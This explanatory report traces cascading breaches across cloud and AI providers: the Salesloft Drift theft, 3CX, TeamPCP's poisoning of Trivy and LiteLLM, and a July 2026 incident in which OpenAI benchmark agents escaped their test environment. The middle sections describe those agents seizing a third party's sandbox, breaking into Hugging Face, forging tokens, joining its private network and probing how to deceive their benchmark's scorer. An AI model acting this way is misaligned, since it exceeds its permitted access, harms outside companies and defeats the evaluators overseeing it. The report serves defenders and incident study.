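# Cascading compromise across cloud and AI providers: how one breach becomes the route to the next

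## What a cascading compromise is and why cloud and AI services are exposed to it

Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code. Salesloft sells software to sales teams. The intruder then entered the cloud environment of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product, and took the digital keys that gave Drift access to its customers' other systems. In August, the intruder used those keys to copy records from the customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales data for companies, and searched them for passwords and keys to more systems.

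A cascading compromise is a series of intrusions across organisations in which each intrusion supplies the means for the next. A hop is a single step in the series, from one party's system to another's. The first two events above come from Salesloft's notice to its customers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They do not make up a hop because Salesloft had bought Drift the year before, as The Record noted, so the intruder was still inside one company. The hop came in August. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced it for Google's threat intelligence group in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, and Larsen put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700, according to CyberScoop. The search for further keys made another hop possible, and each customer had to check its own logs to find out whether one had happened.

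The definition covers any attacker, whether a person, a criminal group, or an agent, which is an AI model that uses tools and takes many actions towards a goal without approval for each one. In a chain of compromises in July 2026, the attackers were agents that nobody had told to attack anyone. Tracing the chain is therefore a separate problem from attribution, which means establishing which machine, account, operator or organisation an attack came from. In the Drift case, Google's researchers could describe the theft in detail but knew the thief only by a working label, UNC6395.

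### The working parts

A cloud provider runs computing services that many customers share. Microsoft's *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (2017) follows the US standards institute NIST in listing the usual features of such a service: customers set it up themselves over a network, draw on a common pool of machines, take more or less as they need it, and pay by use. In the Drift case, Amazon Web Services (AWS) was the provider and Salesloft was its customer. A workload is the software and data that a customer runs on the provider's machines, and Salesloft's was the Drift chat service. Salesloft was itself a provider to the companies that used Drift, and those companies were also customers of Salesforce.

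A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, a key or a token. Software uses tokens, which work for whoever holds them until they expire or someone revokes them. Drift obtained its tokens through OAuth grants, which let a user permit one application to act on their account in another without sharing a password. An administrator approves Drift inside Salesforce, Salesforce issues a token, and Drift presents that token whenever it needs the company's sales records. The company can later cancel this grant without affecting anything else, which it could not do with a shared password. But Drift keeps the token, and SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), an analysis by a security firm, concludes that customers "had extended their trust boundary outward into Salesloft's cloud", although most of them probably saw only an approved app.

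An attacker's reach is the set of systems they can get to from a given starting point. In August 2025, someone holding Drift's tokens could reach systems at hundreds of companies. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the tokens that linked the two services. This closed one route but did nothing about the passwords and keys that customers had left in their own sales records. Larsen and colleagues urged customers to rotate those credentials, which means replacing them and revoking the old ones.

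A build pipeline (also called CI/CD) is the automated system that tests, packages and publishes a company's software each time a programmer finishes a change. The pipeline needs a credential to publish, so an attacker who controls it can issue software in the vendor's name. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running untrusted code. OpenAI, for instance, measures how well its models can break into computers by running them in sandboxes that are supposed to have no open route to the internet.

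### Three ways to make a hop

News reports often call any breach that involves more than one company a "supply-chain attack". The term hides differences in what the attacker takes from the first victim, and therefore in what the second victim could have done to protect itself.

Sometimes the attacker gains only the use of a machine. A launchpad is a compromised outside system from which an attacker attacks another target. It doesn't need to hold credentials for that target, and the two owners may never have dealt with each other. The July 2026 agents attacked Hugging Face, a public library of AI models and datasets, from a sandbox owned by an unrelated third party. The company said the sandbox "had no direct network path to our cluster", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Attackers typically also use a launchpad for command and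 control, the channel through which they send instructions to compromised machines and get results back. They could rent a server for this, but a hijacked server's traffic blends in with contact that the target regards as normal, according to *Compromise Infrastructure* (2020), an entry in the public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry also records that the hacking group APT28 broke into third parties physically near its targets, a foothold that can be used to get in over Wi-Fi. *Compromise Infrastructure* adds that targets cannot easily prevent any of this, because it happens on systems outside their control.

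With inherited access, the attacker uses a credential that the first victim held, as the Drift intruder did. MITRE's *Trusted Relationship* (2018) covers this technique and lists more than a dozen groups that have used it, including HAFNIUM, which took keys from cloud application providers and used them against those providers' customers. Trusted connections between organizations attract attackers partly because they may receive less scrutiny than an ordinary login. But the second victim agreed to the connection at some point, so it can restrict, monitor or cancel that access.

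The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise* defines a supply-chain attack as the manipulation of a product, or the means of delivering it, before the final consumer receives it. In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker may alter the source code, the development tools, an open-source component or the update mechanism. The attacker needs no credential for the victim's systems because the victim installs and runs the altered code.

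Some authorities define supply chain attacks more broadly. For ENISA (2021), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, the term covers any combination of at least two attacks, one on a supplier and one that uses the supplier to reach a customer. ENISA lists abuse of a trusted relationship as a way to carry out the second attack, so the Drift theft would qualify, while a launchpad with no supplier involved would not. ENISA had reasons for a broad definition, since the methods overlap in practice. Of the 24 attacks it studied from January 2020 to early July 2021, about 62 percent exploited customers' trust in their supplier, and 66 percent targeted the supplier's code. The narrower sense is more useful for responders, though, because the remedies differ. Revoking a token ends inherited access at once, but it does not remove a poisoned program that has already run, and a launchpad attack involves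 no token to revoke.

Each of the three labels describes a single hop, and one chain can contain several kinds of hop. In March 2026, for example, attackers released a poisoned version of the security scanner Trivy, then within days used a stolen publishing token to release poisoned versions of LiteLLM, an AI library.

The pattern got its name from an older case, the breach of 3CX, which sells telephone software to businesses and claimed more than 600,000 customers when Krebs on Security (2023) reported on it. In 2022 a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER, a financial trading program made by Trading Technologies, on a personal computer. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* relays the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated. The installer came from Trading Technologies' own website and carried a valid digital signature, but it contained malware.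 The attackers stole the employee's work credentials and used them to enter 3CX's network two days after infecting the computer. They then gathered more credentials until they controlled the systems that built 3CX's Windows and Mac applications, and a poisoned 3CX application went out to customers. Some of the malware inside 3CX also used an address on the Trading Technologies website for command and control. Mandiant linked the attackers to North Korea with high confidence and called the case the first it knew of to lead to "a cascading software supply chain compromise", a phrase quoted in SANS's *3CX Supply Chain Attack Enabled by Trading Technologies Supply Chain Attack* (2023). According to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025), only a subset of systems was affected, and the attackers then concentrated on victims in defence and cryptocurrency. MITRE also says the trading program ran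 inside 3CX's corporate environment, whereas 3CX says it was on a personal machine. If 3CX is right, no rule about software on company computers would have prevented the installation. Trading Technologies objected to the term "supply-chain attack", telling Zero Day (*Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*) that it had never supplied 3CX with software and that the two companies had no relationship. That is fair as a point about contracts, but the lack of a relationship also makes such chains hard to foresee, because a review of 3CX's suppliers would not have identified Trading Technologies.

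### When the platform holds and the customer falls

After attackers stole data from hundreds of Salesforce customers, Google stated in August 2025 that nobody had compromised Google Workspace, its suite of mail and office software, and that the theft did not stem from a flaw in the core Salesforce platform. These statements could both be true despite the theft because of how cloud providers divide the work of security.

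AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* separates security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. The provider is responsible for the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that divides one physical machine among many customers. On a rented virtual machine, the customer is responsible for the operating system and its updates, the applications and the firewall settings. An intruder who gets in through an unpatched flaw in a customer's own application reaches only that customer's workload. The division of responsibility depends on the type of service. A customer that rents AWS's ready-made storage has no operating system to patch, but must still decide who may read the files. Under Microsoft's similar model, the customer is always responsible for its data, endpoints (the laptops, phones and other devices that connect), accounts and access management. For AI services, Microsoft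 takes responsibility for the infrastructure, the hosting of the model and the platform's safeguards. The customer is responsible for how it applies the AI, which includes protecting sensitive data and limiting prompt injection, the hiding of instructions for a model in text that it will read.

The July 2026 intrusion is a clear example. Its launchpad ran on Modal, a company that rents out computing and sandboxes. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the weakness was in a customer's own application, which accepted code from anyone on the internet, and the isolation between that customer and all others held.

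A provider's statement that "our platform was not compromised" can be accurate but of little use to the next victim. The shared responsibility model divides duties between a provider and its customer, but a cascading compromise nearly always involves someone else. When a company lost its Salesforce records through Drift, Salesforce's platform had not been breached, and the company had managed its own access in the ordinary way by approving a well-known product. The failure was at Salesloft, which held the token, and the company had little means of inspecting how Salesloft held it. SpecterOps argues that Salesloft kept secrets for its AWS systems in GitHub, so that "When GitHub fell, AWS fell with it." In September 2025, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, how the intruder got from there to the tokens, or why the tokens were in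 that cloud environment.

### Why AI services are so densely linked

Ordinary web software has connections of all these kinds. AI products tend to need several at once, because a model is most useful at work when it can read data, run code, and act in accounts. Each of these connects the product to another company's systems.

Model hubs such as Hugging Face are built to let anyone upload models and datasets. A hub's own production servers open and read the datasets, for instance to show visitors the first few rows. The first machine to open a malformed or malicious file therefore belongs to the hub and may hold the hub's credentials. OpenAI's account of July 2026 confirms that the agents got in this way, by uploading datasets built to make Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets.

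Companies that host sandboxes sell a place to run untrusted code. AI developers need this because the programs that models write have to be tested. The isolation is meant to protect the host and its other customers from the code, but it offers less protection to anyone outside. If a sandbox has an open internet connection, code inside it can attack another company even when the host's other customers are safe. Modal therefore advises customers to restrict outbound connections to those the application needs and to require a login from whoever sends it code.

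A gateway library such as LiteLLM lets a business write its software once and use models from several providers, because the library passes each request on to the chosen provider. To do this, it needs access to a key for every provider in use, so a compromise of the library could expose them all. Risk Ledger's *The TeamPCP Campaign* cites an estimate by the security firm Wiz that LiteLLM is present in roughly 36 percent of cloud environments. Both firms sell security products, and an environment that contains LiteLLM is not necessarily exposed to any given poisoned version, but even a much lower figure would make one library a direct route to a great many companies. Many of them may not know they have LiteLLM, because it can be installed as a component of another program.

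AI assistants and chat products hold standing permission to work in people's accounts. Drift began as a tool for chatting with visitors to a company's website, but it needed access to sales records to be useful, and some customers had also connected it to their email. Google's first notice, on 26 August 2025, described a theft from Salesforce. Two days later, Google added that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It told all Drift customers to treat all tokens stored in or connected to the product as potentially compromised, whichever service they gave access to. Few mailboxes were read because each token gave access only to an account that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not to other accounts in the same company.

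## A hosted sandbox as launchpad: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in software. By 13 July, agents from that run had broken into Hugging Face, gained administrative access to parts of its production systems and copied some of its private code. Along the way, they used machines, accounts and services belonging to several other parties.

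The two companies reconstructed these events from different records. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) relies heavily on logs the company recovered from the agents' launchpad, while OpenAI could examine the agents' test runs and its own research systems. Hundreds of agents took part, although Hugging Face writes of a single one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but some improvised a message board inside one of its internal services, and about 1,200 agents used it.

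The table shows who owned each part of the chain. "Organization 1" is OpenAI's name for a company it does not identify.

| Owner | Asset | What it gave the agents | Breach of the owner's own platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Test environment and internal package service | A route to the internet and a place to exchange messages | Yes, in its research systems; OpenAI reports no effect on customer data |
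| An unnamed customer of Modal | Application that ran code sent to it over the internet | The launchpad, a machine with an open internet connection | Yes, in the customer's own application |
| Modal | Cloud service that hosted the application | Nothing beyond that customer's machine | No |
| Hugging Face users | 14 leaked credentials | Permission to upload datasets from existing accounts | No; the credentials were already public |
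| A user of Organization 1 | Account for storing software packages | Storage for stolen data and attack files | OpenAI found no evidence of one at Organization 1 |
| Operators of public web services | Testing, screenshot and text-sharing sites | Relays for requests and results | None reported |
| Hugging Face | Dataset servers, clusters, stored keys, private network and code | Wider access, and files connected with the test | Yes |
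| Hugging Face customers | Five datasets | Files connected with the test | No; the agents reached the files through Hugging Face |

### Taking over the launchpad

The agents left OpenAI's test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the internal service that supplied them with software packages. This route to the internet was awkward because every request had to pass through a service built for something else, and they soon found a better base.

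An unnamed customer of Modal was running an application that accepted code from the internet and executed it. OpenAI identifies it as an application for CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym. *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an Axios report that the customer was running ExploitGym itself. In either case, the application was meant to execute other people's code, because a benchmark of this kind has to run an attempted exploit to find out whether it works. It did not check who could submit that code. According to OpenAI, the application required no login, although OpenAI's list of events also includes agents sharing an access key for it.

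The code ran inside a container, a sealed compartment that behaves like a small separate computer. The agents obtained full administrator rights within it on 9 July, but the two companies disagree about the time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed summary of Hugging Face's findings, gives 04:01 UTC for the first administrator-level command. In OpenAI's account, the first confirmed code execution there was at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access was at 11:34. The earlier time is more likely to be right, because Hugging Face had logs from the machine itself and OpenAI's own account shows that at 03:32 agents were already sharing instructions for taking over the application. At first, the agents could run only one command with each submission. By 20:16 that day, they had a standing connection and could work on the machine continuously.

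OpenAI's findings support Modal's statement that the isolation between its customers held. The agents did not need to go further into Modal, because they already had a computer with an open internet connection. They used it to query other companies' services with exposed credentials, forward requests and publish results for other agents to collect. In the summary quoted by Schneier on Security, Hugging Face described it as "a control, staging, and egress base for the entire campaign", where "egress" means the point from which traffic leaves.

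### Leaked credentials, a storage account and borrowed web services

The agents also needed accounts. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face, confirmed that they carried permission to upload, and posted them to the message board. Such a credential lets the holder do what that user could do, but does not give access to the company's internal systems. Any member of the public can register and upload a dataset, but websites try to block automated sign-ups. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on public evidence, describes agents trying to build programs to solve the puzzles that sites use to block such sign-ups. With a leaked credential, they could skip registration.

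Exposed credentials of this kind had been available for some time. On 26 May, six weeks before the July intrusion, other OpenAI agents in an unrelated research run found six of them, and one agent used one to set up a relay on Hugging Face's own hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected with the July intrusion.

Organization 1 runs a service for storing packaged software. On the evening of 9 July, agents found the login details of one of its users in a public archive of pasted text, and 45 minutes later they uploaded their first package to that user's account. Until 13 July, they used the account to store stolen credentials, responses from other services, and files for use in attacks, some against Hugging Face and others against OpenAI. On 13 July, the agents had OpenAI's internal package service fetch one of these files, which gave them administrator control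 of that service. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the misuse of the one account.

Other accounts may also have been compromised. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) reported compromised accounts across four services. OpenAI's report gives the most detail on Hugging Face, Modal's customer and Organization 1. It calls the Organization 1 case "the most notable instance" of access to an outside party's environment, which suggests there were others.

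The relays were ordinary public websites. A relay passes on a request, so the destination sees the relay's address instead of the sender's. It can also carry a request out of a network that blocks direct connections. The agents used a site for testing web requests, sites for sharing text, and services that receive and display messages from programs. In one instance, the agents used a web page screenshot service to fetch data from Hugging Face, then read the data from the screenshot.

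None of these supporting services was a hop under the definition of a cascading compromise. Nobody had to break into the screenshot service, and the leaked credentials were already public when the agents looked for them. The chain of intrusions runs from OpenAI to Modal's customer to Hugging Face. The supporting services still made the chain hard to interrupt, because the agents could easily replace each of them. According to noze, the agents used more than a hundred single-use addresses at one message-receiving service alone.

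### From a stranger's dataset to one worker

Hugging Face uses servers called workers to open uploaded datasets and prepare previews of their first rows. These workers held credentials for other parts of the company's production systems, so an anonymous upload could reach a machine with access to those systems.

The first weakness was in how a worker located a dataset's contents. A dataset can include a description of where its data is stored. Hugging Face checked these descriptions against a list of permitted internet addresses, but, as noze explains, the check did not cover locations on the worker's own disk. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that named the worker's private files as its data. Three minutes later, a worker opened the dataset and returned those files as though they were ordinary rows. They included credentials for Hugging Face's production environment. Within half an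 hour, the credentials were on the agents' message board, and agents in separate test runs later reproduced the technique.

At this stage, the agents could read some of the worker's files but could not run code on it. They gained that ability about eleven and a half hours later through a second weakness, which caused the worker to run part of a dataset's description as code. One agent had already established that this would work but had stopped short of trying it. Another agent then used it. By OpenAI's count, its agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

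The first weakness would have exposed little if the worker had held no valuable credentials. The second would have been serious either way because it gave the agents a foothold inside the company's network, though how far they could go from there depended on that machine's permissions.

### Instructions in a public dataset

On 11 July, an agent wrote a small control program to keep sending instructions to the compromised workers, and had them download and run it. Every five seconds, the program checked a public dataset on Hugging Face for new instructions from the agents, carried out any it found and uploaded the results to the same dataset. The agents therefore never had to connect to the workers directly.

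This arrangement is hard to block because the workers' normal job is to fetch datasets from Hugging Face, so a rule that cut them off from the site would have stopped the previews. Companies often block outgoing traffic to addresses that security firms have linked to crime, but Hugging Face's address would never appear on such a list. The other public services the agents used also have good reputations, as noze points out. Blocking incoming connections would not have helped either, because the worker started each exchange by requesting a file.

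Removing the dataset would have interrupted the channel only briefly, because anyone with permission to upload could create another, and the agents held 14 users' credentials. They also had alternatives to the dataset. In noze's summary of Hugging Face's findings, the main channel was the message-receiving service, and public datasets were one of several places to leave material for collection. OpenAI instead describes a public dataset as the channel for the workers' continuing instructions. The accounts may describe different stages or different groups of agents. Inspecting the content would also have been difficult, because the agents compressed and scrambled much of it. A plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that had passed through.

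A rule that blocked only uploads to datasets with an ordinary user's credential might have worked better. A server that prepares previews has to read datasets, but it may have no reason to upload to them this way. Such a rule is harder to enforce than a block on an address, because the company must distinguish between kinds of request to its own site.

The channel also had a drawback for the attackers and for anyone whose data passed through it, because other people could read it. Agents in a separate test run collected four result files from a public dataset without accessing the workers that had produced them. Fetterman (2026), in *The Great Escape*, an analysis for the security group Cisco Talos, describes the agents' activity as fully traceable through public records.

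### From one worker to the company's private network

Hugging Face runs its software on clusters, which are groups of machines managed together by Kubernetes. Kubernetes decides which machine runs each program and gives programs their own credentials. In a well-configured cluster, a preview worker's credential should allow very little beyond preparing previews.

An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two OpenAI models involved, took over a worker and used its temporary credentials to view that worker and the machine it ran on. According to OpenAI, the cluster denied the agent's requests for wider listings and for the cluster's stored secrets.

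Agents running the other model, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, got past these limits. From a compromised worker, they entered a program with greater privileges and took full control of the machine that hosted both. Shortly before midnight on 11 July, they read a credential for a connector, part of the tool Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. noze reports that a configuration error had put this connector's account in the group with unlimited rights, and that several clusters shared the connector. The stolen credential therefore gave the agents access to all of those clusters.

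OpenAI describes more limited access at that point, saying the agents could list about 54 destinations and had the equivalent of an administrator's view of one cluster, but had not yet changed anything. Early on 12 July, they showed they could also make changes by starting their own programs with deep access to the underlying machines. They had gone from running code on one worker to administrative access on several clusters in less than 13 hours. In noze's assessment, the configuration error mattered more at that point than any of the previously unknown software flaws in the chain. The evidence supports this for the spread between clusters, but the agents would not have reached a worker without the flaws in dataset processing.

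Meanwhile, the agents had stolen secrets that let them reach Hugging Face from outside, including a signing key that Hugging Face's systems used to mark tokens as genuine. Anyone with such a key can issue tokens that the systems will accept, instead of stealing them. On 12 July, an agent working on the Modal-hosted machine used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's Hugging Face account.

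The agents had also found a key to the company's VPN, a private network that connects its machines over the internet. Tailscale (2026), the maker of the VPN, explains that the key came from a single store of 136 secrets. Hugging Face used the key to admit the temporary machines of its build pipeline. Because those machines come and go, the key was reusable, and any machine could use it from anywhere. The agents copied it to a series of outside sandboxes and enrolled 181 machines over several days. (noze gives 181 as the number of enrolled devices that the agents reached, but Tailscale is probably the better source.) Tailscale found no flaw in its software, since the VPN had admitted machines that held a valid key.

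At 22:59 UTC on 12 July, by OpenAI's timing, the Modal-hosted machine joined Hugging Face's private network. When the agents took over that machine on 9 July, it had no direct path to Hugging Face's clusters, so they had to get in by uploading datasets like any other user. They then used what they stole inside Hugging Face to make the machine appear to be part of the company's network, with the access of a build machine. Within two hours of joining, they had used this connection to download four private code repositories that Hugging Face's network rules had until then blocked from outside access.

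The return link also made the agents harder to remove, because they no longer depended on the compromised workers. If Hugging Face had only cleaned those workers and repaired the flaws in dataset processing, the launchpad would still have been on the private network. To shut it out, the company also had to revoke the VPN key and remove every machine enrolled with that key. It couldn't repair the launchpad itself, which belonged to another company's customer.

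On 13 July, the agents used another stolen key to change code in one of Hugging Face's private repositories. They opened a draft request to merge the change and triggered the build pipeline, which ran a small program that sent a signal over the network. If they had got an altered product released, the compromise could have spread to people who use Hugging Face's software. The request was closed and its branch deleted, and nothing reached production.

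### The extent of the damage

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and sorted them into some 6,280 groups. The recovered actions span about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents spent only about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face; the company had to correct its own wording on this. Its customers' data was exposed only during that shorter period, but the agents controlled the Modal customer's machine for most of the full four and a half days.

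According to the daily totals in noze, the agents took nearly 5,000 actions, more than a quarter of the total, on 9 and 10 July, before they had entered Hugging Face. They took another 7,677 on 11 July, the day they got in. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's staff concluded that the number of attempts was itself the advantage, because AI agents raise "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced" (quoted by Willison, 2026, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). A human team could have found the same weaknesses, but would have had to abandon more ideas for lack of time.

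Hugging Face reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. They also read an internal database and took the four code repositories. The stolen credentials covered the company's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and included dozens of keys for other companies' services. Swarm traces adds that agents searched Hugging Face's Slack for information about their test. Each of the keys for other companies' services could have been used to extend the intrusion, though the agents seem to have been interested in the benchmark.

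Some stolen files ended up on public pages. One agent encrypted a 16-megabyte private CyberGym archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. OpenAI also says agents copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one and read ten protected rows of a model-evaluation dataset. Hugging Face's count of five datasets may be slightly too low, because it is unclear whether those five include all of this material.

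The intrusion affected no public models, datasets, hosted applications or packages, apart from material the agents uploaded themselves. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's first notice, had already reported that its published software was clean, and the later review found that the published files matched their expected digital fingerprints. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys, according to Dubach. On the machines it examined, the company found no sign that the agents had changed the internal database or extracted it in bulk.

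These findings have limits. Dubach warns that a clean release record does not mean the agents lacked the power to alter code, and they did have it. According to noze's summary, which predates OpenAI's detailed report, the review found no unauthorised changes to the code, but OpenAI describes a change to a private repository. Both accounts can be true if Hugging Face meant changes that remained after it deleted the draft. The finding on bulk extraction covers only one database, and OpenAI lists a large removal of data from Hugging Face's cloud storage on 13 July, including encrypted data from an internal tool and that tool's full code history.

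The agents showed some restraint. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that whenever an agent sent the cloud service a potentially destructive command, it requested a simulation rather than actual execution. This is good evidence that the agents were not trying to wreck the systems. The intrusion still caused harm, because the agents actually started programs, altered code and enrolled machines, and the company had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the stolen credentials.

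### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face inferred that the agents had broken in to cheat on their test, ExploitGym. To pass, an agent is supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. An agent that found worked solutions could pass without doing this. Agents had guessed that Hugging Face might store such solutions, and the five datasets they opened were consistent with an attempt to cheat.

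Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion after examining about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they had little need for an answer key. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained through the intended weakness. They were therefore looking for a way to deceive the scorer, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

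This is the stronger evidence about motive, because Hugging Face could see only what the agents did and had to infer why. It still has weaknesses, because the researchers spent six days at OpenAI, left much of the reading to AI tools that they call often unreliable, and gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information from their report. The two explanations also overlap, since in both the agents wanted material about the benchmark to get a passing score they had not earned.

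Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some tasks involve weaknesses that cannot be exploited, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. An agent with such a task could pass only by cheating, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be unusually persistent. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never built the transcript check that the agents were trying to get round. The flags that the agents could already generate would have been enough to pass.

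## Stolen publishing credentials and poisoned software: from Trivy to LiteLLM and beyond

The agents that broke into Hugging Face triggered its build pipeline but released no altered software. Four months earlier, a criminal group called TeamPCP had released altered software several times. In March 2026 it published poisoned versions of Trivy, a free security scanner, and stole credentials from organisations that ran them. Within a week, those credentials had led to poisoned versions of two more tools, KICS and LiteLLM, and to the theft of data from the European Commission.

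### How a scanner can give away publishing rights

A build pipeline often runs a security scanner on software before uploading the package to a public registry, from which other people install it. PyPI, the main registry for Python software, accepts a new version from anyone who presents the project's publishing token.

Many teams store the token as an environment variable, a named value that programs in the pipeline can read. The scanner doesn't need a publishing token, but it can read one if it runs in the same environment as the publishing step. An attacker who poisons the scanner can therefore collect publishing tokens from the projects that use it. The attacker can then upload a poisoned version of one of those projects, and some of the users who install it run pipelines with publishing tokens of their own.

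After the first theft, the attackers don't need to find a new flaw in anyone's software. Each victim installs a real product from its usual source, and the registry accepts the upload because the token is valid. The table shows what the attackers took at each point in the March campaign. The campaign branches because the Commission, Checkmarx and LiteLLM all lost credentials through Trivy.

| Date in 2026 | Victim | What the attackers took | What it opened |
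|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | Trivy, owned by Aqua Security | A privileged token and other project secrets | Trivy's code and release process |
| 19 March | European Commission | A key to its Amazon cloud accounts | Data from websites of up to 71 hosting clients |
| By 23 March | Checkmarx, maker of KICS | Credentials for GitHub | Its code repositories and the release of poisoned files |
| By 24 March | LiteLLM | A publishing token for PyPI | Two poisoned versions of LiteLLM |
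| Late March | Mercor | Not disclosed; the poisoned LiteLLM sought every credential on a machine | Some data about its experts and customers |

### The first theft and the incomplete rotation

Trivy's maintainers keep its code on GitHub and build it with GitHub's automation service. GitHub lets strangers propose changes to public code, and a mistake in Trivy's settings gave such proposals access to the project's secrets. In late February, someone exploited this to steal a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026).

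It is unclear who carried out the February theft. StepSecurity, a firm that protects build pipelines, blames an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw, which used a stolen token on 28 February to make Trivy's repository private and delete many of its past releases. Talbot (2026) describes the bot as running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. BoostSecurity's early analysis, *20 Days Later* (2026), instead links a different GitHub account to a theft of secrets on 27 February, so two intruders may have exploited the same mistake. TeamPCP was already active by then. Morag's *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* (2026) had described its mass break-ins at badly configured cloud systems, which it used for extortion and mining cryptocurrency. But no public evidence shows that the group planned the February theft.

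The maintainers disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated their credentials over a few days, but they did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. Aqua's security advisory on GitHub, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), raises the possibility that the attacker used a token that still worked to read the new secrets during the rotation. There is firmer evidence that some access survived. *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), an analysis by the threat intelligence company CloudSEK, draws on Aqua's chronology to show that suspicious activity continued after 1 March through another user's token, which was used again in the attack of 19 March.

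### Poisoned scanners in other people's pipelines

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers used one of Trivy's service accounts to start the project's release process, which published a poisoned version of the scanner. They also altered two add-ons that run Trivy inside GitHub pipelines. Users normally request an add-on by a version label, and anyone who controls the project can move that label to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels on one add-on, and all seven on the other, to malicious code. Pipelines that had used the same version for months began running that code without anyone choosing to update.

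The poisoned add-ons searched the machine for cloud keys, access tokens, passwords and other secrets, and sent what they found to the attackers. They then ran the normal scan, so the user saw the expected results.

Aqua says it identified and contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, less than three hours after it began. But the advisory shows that the poisoned scanner stayed available for another hour, and that the main add-on remained dangerous until about 05:40 the next morning, about 12 hours after the attack began. A busy company's pipelines might run hundreds of times in that period.

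Some users escaped because they had pinned the add-on, requesting it by a fingerprint of its exact contents instead of a label. Pinning did not protect everyone, because older copies of the main add-on fetched the second add-on by its label. A pipeline could pin the first and still run a poisoned copy of the second. Aqua's paid products also escaped. The company builds them in a separate environment and adds changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

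Aqua Security acknowledged that the attackers had re-established access after its initial containment. On 22 March, the attackers used separately stolen credentials to publish two more poisoned versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a registry for packaged software. These versions stayed up for about ten hours. Someone also made Aqua's internal code repositories public the same day.

### From Trivy to KICS and LiteLLM

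KICS is another free scanner, owned by Aqua's competitor Checkmarx, that looks for security mistakes in the files that describe how to set up cloud systems. On 23 March, the security firm Wiz identified a compromise of the KICS add-on for GitHub pipelines, which gave attackers a way to reach its users' pipelines. According to The Hacker News (2026), Checkmarx said attackers had used credentials obtained through the Trivy attack to access its GitHub repositories and publish malicious files.

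LiteLLM's turn came the next day. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded a poisoned version to PyPI, and a second followed soon afterwards. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, gave three reasons why a compromised scanner could lead to this:

- All the steps in LiteLLM's pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read credentials meant for other steps.
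- The publishing credentials were long-lived secrets stored as environment variables, and would keep working after the pipeline had finished.
- LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy, so its pipeline accepted a poisoned version automatically.

Each of these choices was common, and changing any one of them would probably have prevented the theft or reduced its value.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers appear to have bypassed its pipeline and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. They did not need to alter LiteLLM's source code, so anyone who compared the published packages with the source would have seen a difference, but few users do this. People who installed LiteLLM from its source on GitHub were safe, as were those who used its official container image, a ready-to-run package, because LiteLLM built that image from components locked to specific versions.

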